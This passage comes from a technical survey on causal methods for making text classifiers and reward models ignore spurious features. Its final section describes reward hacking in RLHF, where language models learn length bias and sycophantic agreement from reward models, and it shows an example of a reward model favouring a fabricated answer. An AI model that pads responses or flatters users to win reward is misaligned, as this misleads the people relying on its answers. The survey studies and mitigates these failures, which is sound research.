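| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
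| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The editors had no reason to change words such as "horror" and "romantic", so each of these words appeared equally often with both labels in the combined data, and simple linear models stopped using them. On unedited Amazon reviews, training on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews also raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%, although one of the five classifiers did slightly worse.

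The edits also left traces that let BERT tell edited film reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A model could learn one rule for edited text and another for ordinary text. The gains on Amazon reviews suggest that this was not the main effect. For sentence pairs, the classifiers did little better than guessing at telling edited text from original text.

### When editors change only some of the core features

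Human editors tend to choose the easiest change that reverses the label. Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this can teach a model to ignore the core features editors leave unchanged, because those features appear with both labels, just as spurious features do. If editors always change a review's verb, for example, the model learns that only verbs matter.

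Their proof uses a linear model with a label of +1 or −1. Each feature equals the label times a fixed strength, plus noise with variance 1. The squared strengths add up to 1 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones. Let a be the share of the core total that comes from the features the editors reverse. On test data where the spurious features are random, the researchers measure how far a model's predictions are from those of the best model that uses only core features.

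Without any edited data, the mean squared gap is 1/6, or about 0.17. With incomplete edits, it works out as

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

If the edits cover a quarter of the core total, the gap is 0.30, so the edited data do harm. If they cover three quarters, the gap is 0.07. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits are worse than none whenever a is below about 0.77. Solving their equations as printed gives a threshold of 0.5, so incomplete edits can be worse than none, but in fewer cases than they claim.

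They then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edited sentence pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa models on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared them with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Test edits | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Changed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

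Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and lowered it on the others, though broader types did better. In a question-answering dataset, for example, training on examples with replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. Using more types of edit with the same number of examples also raised accuracy on another dataset, MNLI.

Edited pairs helped less with more training data and a stronger model. On MNLI, they helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With small training sets of equal size, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, could already learn a wider range of core features from ordinary examples.

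The edits even strengthened a known shortcut. Workers often created contradictions by inserting words such as "not", which made negation a better predictor of contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

One possible remedy is to go beyond minimal edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes, and the resulting data beat human-edited examples for sentiment classification in some settings.

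### When the label should have changed

Automatic editing takes little effort, but the edited examples still need labels. Many methods assume that the original label still applies. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, using 1,000 machine-edited sentences from film reviews. People labelled 100 of the sentences. One version of the training data kept the original labels for the other 900, except where the edit negated the sentence. Another version took those labels from a classifier trained on the 100 human-labelled pairs to predict how an edit affects a label.

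| Training data | Error on IMDB | Error on Yelp | Error on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited sentences | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| Edited, original labels kept | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| Edited, learned labels | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Edited, learned labels, most informative edits chosen | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% |

Keeping the original labels on the edited examples was worse than adding no edited data. A small amount of human labelling was enough to make the edited data helpful, at least for short sentences with an obvious sentiment.

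### When the editor has to guess the context

An edit that is accurate for the most likely reading of a text can be wrong for another reading. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) gives an example about helpful reviews. In it, 90% of reviewers are straightforward, so they sound positive about products they like and negative about those they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic, and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about those they like.

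An editor who sees a positive review will assume the reviewer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time if reviewers like half of all products. The editor therefore writes a negative version, but if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the true counterfactual is a neutral review. A model trained on these edits learns to make the same predictions for positive and negative reviews, but its predictions for neutral ones can be completely different.

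Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context never gives more invariance than considering every context, and can give less. They propose making an edited version for each likely context, for example by suggesting different contexts to human editors. In the review example, the gap would also close if the training data included neutral reviews and the editor recognised them as sarcastic praise, because the counterfactuals of those reviews are positive. The problem is therefore most serious for contexts too rare to appear in the training data.

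Recorded background information can also reduce the guesswork. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies hospital notes, where a doctor's writing style can become a spurious feature because patients with certain conditions see certain doctors. The goal was to produce versions of each note as other caregivers would have written it. If one doctor mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, a language model that imitates this doctor may invent high readings for another doctor's patient.

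CATO uses medications and laboratory results to find similar patients. Suppose the same caregiver wrote early notes for patients A and B, but a different caregiver wrote B's discharge summary. CATO turns each note into a list of numbers, calculates how B's numbers changed between the two notes, and adds that change to A's early note. The result stands in for the summary that the second caregiver would have written about A. This estimate is valid only if the recorded data include whatever influences both the choice of caregiver and the text, and if a change of caregiver has the same effect on similar patients.

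The researchers trained models on one large hospital dataset to identify medical conditions, then tested them on notes from elsewhere. CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training. Adding notes that a language model generated without this matching gave the best results on the original hospital's data, but did worse on the outside notes than every method designed for distribution shift.

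A test on restaurant reviews gave a similar result. The researchers made mentions of food correlate with the rating in training, then changed the relationship in the test data. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 62% with unguided extra reviews, 68% with reweighting and 75% with CATO.

Feder and colleagues also derived a limit on the error that a model can have on data where style and condition are unrelated. With probability at least 1 − δ,

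error ≤ error on the augmented training data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

N is the number of original examples, D is the average distance between the generated texts and the true counterfactuals, and λ is the extra error of the best classifier for the generated data. Adding data shrinks only the square-root term, so if the edits are systematically wrong, D and λ remain however many edits there are.

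In a simulation with deliberately poor edits, augmentation still beat reweighting unless the corruption was severe, even when the edits moved the spurious feature only about 20% of the way to its new value. This is encouraging, but the edits were incomplete and left the core features unchanged, which is the less harmful kind of error in the linear example above.

### When some errors help

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) describes a process that can correct its own mistakes. A selector network chooses the one sentence in a review that best predicts the label. To make a counterfactual, a program replaces that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label. A new selector then learns from both the original and edited reviews, and the process repeats.

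Suppose the label is about a beer's smell, and the review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the selector wrongly chooses the second sentence and the program replaces it with "It tastes terrible", the edited review has a negative label. Taste now matches the label in both versions and smell does not, so the error strengthens the shortcut. If the replacement is "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself, but taste no longer predicts the label in the edited copy. Plyler and Chi show that errors of this second kind let the process tolerate a less accurate selector.

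In their simplified model, the error rate falls with each round only if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, it rises until the selector settles on the spurious feature. The researchers compared the selected sentences with those that people had marked as relevant. The table gives the average share that matched over three runs.

| Aspect of the review | No edits | One round | Final round |
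|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Beer: feel in the mouth | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 points for feel in the mouth and 17 for cleanliness in the final round. A developer without human-marked sentences could not easily tell whether the process had started on the right side of the threshold.

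### Cancelling errors by rewriting twice

When rewriting a text, language models often make unrequested improvements, such as correcting its spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to remove the resulting bias when measuring a model's reliance on a feature. The paper studies reward models, which score language models' responses during training, but the idea applies to any model that scores text.

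The usual method compares an original text with its rewrite. RATE compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original value of the feature. For a text y that has the feature, the measured effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the model's score and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the feature. For a text that lacks the feature, RATE subtracts the score of the second rewrite from that of the first. Both texts in each comparison have been through the language model, so both have corrected spelling.

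To test this, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the bias of the single-rewrite method grew with the number of typing errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

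RATE's average is provably unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the other features. RATE would not correct the error in the linear example above if rewriting a review as praise always added detail and rewriting it as a complaint always removed it. The two rewrites would differ in detail, so the measured effect would still be off by 0.4. The proof also applies only to averages over many texts, so it does not guarantee that any single pair is accurate enough to use in a penalty.

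*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties when training reward models, to offset accidental changes that its edits may have made to spurious features.

### How good are language models' edits?

Researchers usually judge counterfactual texts by three automatic measures, described in *iFlip* (2026): how often the edit changes a classifier's prediction, how similar the new text is to the original, and how fluent it is. A rewrite that adds a little extra detail could score well on all three. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how many of the changes fall on words that people marked as evidence for the label. This can reveal edits in the wrong place, but it requires human annotation.

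Whether an edit is correct also depends on which counterfactual the developer wants. If enthusiasm leads customers to write more detail, an edit that changes only the tone misses part of the causal effect. An edit made under the instruction to "change nothing else" therefore measures a different quantity. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that defines the counterfactual explicitly. They wrote causal models for three kinds of text, including CVs, and had a language model turn each set of facts into prose. To make a counterfactual, they changed one fact, recalculated everything downstream of it, and generated the text again with the same random inputs. The texts are artificial, but the correct counterfactual is known. Of the methods they compared for estimating how much a fact influences a model's prediction, the best overall was to find a similar existing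 text in which the fact differed, rather than generate a new one.

Even a careful edit changes the wording as well as the feature, and many models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases of similar length.

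When models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, gender still had a clear effect under this comparison. Yang and colleagues found that comparing the models' probabilities detected effects far better than counting changed answers, because a fall in confidence from 95% to 85% leaves the answer the same. For the medical questions, however, penalizing differences in a model's outputs between gender-swapped versions would probably reduce mostly its general sensitivity to wording, so a fall in the penalty would be weak evidence that the model relied less on gender.

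## What if the causal assumptions are wrong or cannot be tested?

Developers must rely on assumptions about how the data arose to decide which features a model should ignore, even if they have perfect counterfactual examples. Errors in most of these assumptions are hard to detect from the training data.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong | Can training data reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
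| The arrows in the graph point the right way | The penalty enforces the wrong independence condition | Sometimes, with several recorded variables or sources |
| No hidden variable influences both feature and label | A spurious feature appears to affect the label | Usually not, with a single source |
| Overlap: every combination of feature and label occurs | The method has to guess about the missing combinations | Yes, for recorded features |
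| The list of candidate features is complete | Reliance on an unlisted feature goes unpenalised | Not until someone records the feature |
| The mechanisms stay fixed in use | A relationship that the model depends on changes | No, because the change comes later |

Overlap is the easiest assumption to check, because a developer can count the cases in each group. If sentiment matches the label in 99% of 1,000 reviews, only ten reviews go against the correlation. The training data must also cover the core features. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study models that must work on data from unseen sources, and assume that the training sources together include every value of the core features. A developer cannot count these values if the core feature is an unrecorded property of a text or image.

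### Two graphs that produce the same table

Suppose the shop has recorded only the sentiment of 1,000 reviews and whether readers voted them helpful.

| | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 400 | 100 |
| Complaint | 100 | 400 |

One possible explanation is that readers like praise. In that case, sentiment influences the votes directly, and changing a complaint to praise raises its chance of a helpful vote from 20% to 80%, a causal effect of 0.6.

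Another possible explanation is the product's popularity, which the shop did not record. In this case, popular products would receive only praise and unpopular ones only complaints. Readers would find 80% of reviews of popular products and 20% of reviews of unpopular products helpful, whatever their tone. Changing a review's sentiment would then have no effect on whether readers find it helpful.

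Both graphs produce exactly this table, so, as in Lin and colleagues' example of two worlds, collecting more reviews would not show which graph is correct. The general reason is that causal properties are not properties of the joint distribution of inputs and labels (*Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 2021). Yet AutoACER should preserve an influence of 0.6 under one graph and remove it under the other.

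The shop could settle the question with an experiment, flipping a coin for each review to decide whether readers see a praising or a complaining version, with everything else unchanged. If sentiment drives the votes, readers will find 80% of the praise and 20% of the complaints helpful. If popularity drives them, both figures will be about 50%. With 20 reviews in each version, a gap of 0.6 would be nearly four standard errors from zero. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 would require roughly 1,600 reviews in each version.

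The experiment has to measure how readers respond. Showing the two versions to the trained model would measure its reliance on sentiment, which could be high whichever causal graph is correct.

### Replacing the graph with several environments

A causal graph of individual pixels or words makes little sense, so Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to work without one. IRM uses data from several "environments", such as different websites or hospitals, to search for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them.

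One of their examples can be retold with reviews. Detail, X₁, influences helpfulness, Y, and reviewers who receive many votes add thank-you notes, X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² differs between websites. The table gives the weights that predict best on each.

| Features used | Website with σ² = 10 | Website with σ² = 20 |
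|---|---|---|
| Detail only | 1 | 1 |
| Thank-you notes only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both (detail / notes) | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.05 / 0.95 |

Only the weight for detail alone stays the same. An ordinarily trained model would rely mostly on the thank-you notes, which would be useless on a website that did not allow them.

IRM splits the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a part w that turns them into predictions. With Rₑ as the average error in environment e, it minimises

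Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible choice for Φ in every environment.

Each constraint is a training problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a practical version. In it, Φ produces the prediction itself, w is a single multiplier fixed at 1, and training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment.

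### Proofs that invariant risk minimisation can fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method itself. It proves that when the input is a linear mixture of core and spurious features, IRM finds the best invariant model only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look stable across environments.

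Suppose there are two spurious features, sentiment and exclamation marks, with the same amount of noise on every website.

| Average among helpful reviews (opposite sign among unhelpful ones) | Website 1 | Website 2 | New website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclamation marks | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum is the same on both training websites. A model that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than one that uses only core features, so IRM selects it. On the new website, the sum favors the wrong label. A third training website where both averages were 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum there would be 4.

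When the mixture is not linear, having more environments than spurious features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features near the training cases and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, but it can be wrong about 97.5% of the time in a sufficiently different environment where the correlations reverse. They prove that such a model exists, but not that training would find it.

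In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a simpler failure of the practical version. If we restate their example using reviews, detail agrees with the label 90% of the time on every website. Sentiment agrees 80% of the time on one training website, 75% on the other and 10% on a new one. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

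| Model | Website 1 | Website 2 | New website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full version | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse on the new website than ordinary training because its penalty tests only the overall scale of the predictions. For detailed, positive reviews, the model predicts 0.96, but the true average label is 0.95 on the first website and 0.93 on the second. For detailed, negative reviews, it predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel out in the penalty's test of scale. They cancel however often sentiment agrees with the label, so adding similar websites does not help.

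The failure was milder with neural networks and coloured digits. The practical version did about as well as ordinary training on this example, and clearly better on Arjovsky and colleagues' original one. But Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is fragile when data are limited. In another example, with three environments, IRM found the core feature when the agreement rates were exact. When they changed the rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, the strictest form of the practical version predicted 0 for every case. A weaker penalty can tolerate such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

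### Why no single independence condition is enough

Other methods that use data from several environments require the model's features to be independent of the source among examples with the same label. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that a model can meet this condition perfectly and still fail. In their example, adapted here to reviews, a review is helpful if its detail score is above zero. Each website adds a fixed amount to the score, and the model receives both the inflated score and the amount added.

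| | Website 1 | Website 2 | New website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| True detail, helpful reviews | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| True detail, unhelpful reviews | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Inflated score, helpful reviews | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Inflated score, unhelpful reviews | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

Scores are spread evenly over each range. Within each label, the inflated score has the same distribution on both training websites, so it passes the independence test. A cut-off of 1.5 is 100% accurate on those websites, but on the new website it misses three quarters of the helpful reviews and is 62.5% accurate. Subtracting the added amount would give perfect accuracy everywhere, but this rule fails the independence test because true detail differs between the two training websites.

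Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is valid for every dataset, because a spurious feature can be linked to the label in different ways. Their conditions allow for sources that differ in their core features, as these websites do.

| Link between spurious feature and label | Where the core features are independent of the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| None | Within each source, whether or not the label is held fixed |
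| Confounding | Within each source, without holding the label fixed |
| Label influences feature | Among cases with the same source and label |
| Selection | Among cases with the same source and label |

No single condition works both when the label and the feature are confounded and when the label influences the feature, so a method that always uses the same condition will be wrong in one of these cases.

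The features in one dataset can also relate to the label in different ways. Kaur and colleagues coloured and rotated handwritten digits so that colour depended on the label and rotation did not. Ordinary training reached 25.2% accuracy on data from an unseen source, and the best of 14 other existing methods reached 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Their own method, which applies the appropriate condition to each feature, reached 54.1%. On photographs of toys that varied in lighting and camera angle, it reached 69.6%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training. When they swapped the two features' roles in the graph, accuracy fell to 65.1%, losing most of the gain.

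Vuong and colleagues explain that a model that works on every source must be the best possible on each training source, which a developer can test. But guaranteeing success on other sources requires a further condition, such as training sources that cover every combination of core and spurious features. With only a few sources, a developer cannot verify any of the further conditions that Vuong and colleagues list.

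### Tests that can reject a graph

Many graphs imply that certain variables are independent once others are held fixed, and a developer can test this in the recorded data. For example, if sentiment affects helpfulness only through detail, praise and complaints with the same amount of detail should be equally helpful. A clear violation means the graph is wrong, perhaps because it omits a confounder.

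Such tests often give false alarms, especially when they hold many variables fixed. If a graph implies 20 independences and the tests reject six, the developer needs to know whether six is a lot. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) compare the graph with versions that have the same arrows but randomly shuffled variable names. They consider the original falsified if more than 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few violations as it does.

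The comparison is meaningful only if few of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original. In a chain of three variables, A → B → C, two of the six orders imply the same independences, so the test can't falsify the graph at the 5% level. In a chain of five, only two of the 120 orders do. Eulig and colleagues found that graphs drawn by experts or inferred from data by algorithms often did no better than random ones. Passing the test shows only that the graph fits better than most shuffled versions. It does not distinguish the graph from others that imply the same independences. The two graphs for the shop's table imply no independences that the shop could test.

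Data from several sources sometimes reveal more. Kaur and colleagues show that independence tests can identify how attributes are linked to the label in their simplest graph, provided that every attribute is recorded and all those correlated with the label have the same type of link. For example, if the label is independent of the source once the attribute is fixed, the link is selection. If the core features also vary between sources, the tests can't distinguish the types, and someone has to specify which one applies.

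Researchers can also test a graph with unusual events, which act as accidental experiments. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) calculate how surprising each variable's value is, given the values of its supposed causes. They leave out the variable that the event disturbed directly.

Suppose a campaign fills the shop's website with praise for a day, but the share of helpful votes stays normal. If sentiment drove the votes, a share that low might have had a 0.1% chance of occurring. With four variables to test, the chance that at least one would be this surprising is 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.4%, so the shop could reject the graph. One event is enough if the shop can estimate these probabilities and knows which variables the event disturbed, or at least how many it could have. A wrong graph can still pass if its errors do not make any value look surprising.

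### Checks for hidden confounding

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect must be zero. The shop could estimate the effect of a review's sentiment on the product's sales in the year before the review was written. Sentiment cannot change past sales, so a clearly non-zero estimate would mean that something else, such as popularity, influences both. An estimate near zero would be evidence against popularity as a confounder, but not against a confounder that affects votes without affecting sales. Image rotation worked like a negative control for Kumar and colleagues' estimator, which wrongly estimated a clear effect for rotation when the spurious correlation was strong.

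*Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) cites a method by Karlsson and Krijthe that uses several observational datasets to detect hidden confounding without an experiment. The datasets must share a causal graph with certain properties, so the method replaces one untested assumption with another.

Sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. In the shop's table, 80% of praise is helpful, but nobody knows how many complaints would have been helpful if they had been praise. Suppose this unknown rate is within γ of 80%, and the rate for praise rewritten as complaints is within γ of the observed 20%. Half the reviews are praise, so the effect must lie between

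0.6 − γ and 0.6 + γ.

At γ = 0, there is no confounding and the effect is 0.6. At γ = 0.2, the effect is between 0.4 and 0.8. It can be zero only if γ is at least 0.6, which is the value of γ in the popularity graph. However strong the confounding is, the effect must be between −0.2 and 0.8, because rates must be between 0% and 100%.

The calculation shows how much confounding a conclusion can withstand, but the table contains no information about the true value of γ. The shop would have to judge whether a hidden cause as strong as popularity is plausible. For AutoACER, the calculation also shows whether confounding could reverse the ranking of two features. If the estimates were 0.6 for one feature and 0.1 for another, and the same limit applied to both, their order would hold for any γ below 0.25.

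### What a small experiment can establish

Experiments are usually expensive, so researchers often combine a small one with a large observational dataset. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan et al., 2025) proves that combining them can show that an estimate is biased, but cannot confirm that it is unbiased without further assumptions.

Fawkes and colleagues' theorem concerns the effect for each kind of case. For a given kind of review, the bias is the difference between the true effect and the observational estimate. A developer might want to confirm that the bias is within some tolerance, such as 0.05, for every kind of review. Fawkes and colleagues show that if a test wrongly confirms this at most 5% of the time, it will also confirm it at most 5% of the time when it is true. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and answering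 "confirmed" at random in 5% of cases.

The proof adds a narrow spike to the bias. Suppose the estimate is correct for almost every review but badly wrong for one rare kind, which makes up one review in 100,000. An experiment with 1,000 reviews has a 99% chance of including none of that kind, in which case its results would be the same with or without the spike. A larger experiment would not solve this, because the spike could be even narrower.

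This also limits how much an experiment can add to a sensitivity analysis. If an experiment showed that the average effect of sentiment was at most 0.1, γ would have to be at least 0.5. But an experiment that found an effect of exactly 0.6 would not show that γ was zero, because biases in different kinds of review could cancel out. Fawkes and colleagues prove that experimental data can put a lower limit on the strength of confounding, but not a useful upper limit.

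A developer can estimate the bias by assuming that it changes smoothly, so that similar reviews have similar biases. Fawkes and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, which also estimates the uncertainty. In two tests, they generated the bias from a Gaussian process, so the assumption was correct. The method predicted effects more accurately than two alternatives, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 79% and 83% of the time.

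Experiments are still useful for the methods in this field, despite the theorem. AutoACER needs only the average effect of each attribute, which a randomised experiment can estimate with a known margin of error. The shop's coin-flip experiment would reliably distinguish an average effect of 0.6 from zero, but it would not show that sentiment was harmless for every kind of review.

Even an average effect may not carry over to a different population. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) warns that if a trial's patients differ from those in the observational data and the treatment's effect varies from person to person, the trial and observational estimates can have opposite signs even when the observational method works correctly. A disagreement between them is therefore evidence of confounding only if the populations are comparable.

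When no experiment is possible, past comparisons between observational and experimental results give a rough idea of how far to trust observational estimates. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a review of medical studies from 1985 to 1998 that found little evidence that observational estimates differed systematically from those of randomised trials. In advertising, common observational methods often failed to measure the true effect with the data companies usually have. Predicting clicks or helpful votes probably resembles advertising more than medicine, since many of the reasons for people's choices go unrecorded.

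## How are causal methods used to train reward models?

An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so developers often train language models on people's preferences instead of fixed labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any response. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If the reward model favours a spurious feature, the language model learns to include that feature in its responses, which is a form of reward hacking.

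A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r. The standard Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which does not depend on why annotators preferred a response. If they choose the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the longer response higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

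The next stage can greatly amplify this preference. It trains the language model to maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the results. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.85 for the longer response multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by about 4,800.

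Annotators may also favour responses that agree with them (sycophancy) or that look polished. In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), the reward model FsfairX scored two answers about why leaves change colour. It preferred a long answer with bold text that invented an "autumn hormone" to a short, plain answer that was correct. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, FsfairX chose correctly in 95% of pairs where the better response was longer and 78% where it was shorter.

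### Penalising dependence on the spurious feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They sort responses into bins by length, or by another named feature, and minimise

average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′),

where Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in bin m and the sum covers all pairs of bins. A conditional version compares the bins separately among chosen and rejected responses.

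In the paper's causal graph, the response's quality and length both influence the annotator's choice. As with helpful votes, this graph supports only the unconditional version, but the conditional version did better in several tests.

One test of agreement used prompts that each contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. They then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. This share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

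However, the user's tentative answer in this template is always correct, so the model is right to agree. The test shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it doesn't show that the model would correct a mistaken user.

In another test, the researchers trained review classifiers on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts per dataset. The bias score measures how far the concept's presence shifts predictions towards either label, and zero is best.

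| Accuracy when the concept is present / size of bias score | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% / 13.9 | 73.9% / 18.2 | 67.0% / 9.9 |
| Unconditional penalty | 97.7% / 3.8 | 88.0% / 11.7 | 65.3% / 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6% / 0.6 | 57.6% / 6.2 | 82.4% / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets. On IMDB, however, it left the model only slightly better than guessing, and a model that guesses at random would also show no bias. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off between bias and performance to future work.

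The researchers tested for length bias on a set of general instructions, comparing their two penalties with an ordinary reward model that subtracted points for length. Both penalties led to higher win rates against the starting model than the ordinary reward model did. As λ rose, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in length bias.

### Teaching quality with edited pairs and ties

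Wang and colleagues' method requires the developer to name the spurious feature, whereas Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from features that should affect the reward. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, lists five attributes of a good response, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

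An improved response may also be longer, so these pairs could still teach a preference for length. To counter this, Crome attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither response answers the new question, but any difference in length or style remains. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest at Δ = 0. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign that would push tied scores apart, but its text makes the intention clear.)

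A reward model trained with ties of this kind can still prefer longer responses to relevant questions. For example, a reward of relevance × (quality + length) would give both responses zero when they were off topic but still favour longer responses to the real question. Even so, every version of Crome trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on improved and worsened responses.

The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence, which made the training set about 3.5 times as large. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, which adds responses from other questions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for models built on Gemma-2-9B that take both responses as input together. reWordBench consists of RewardBench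 pairs altered in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding typing errors.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, all | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
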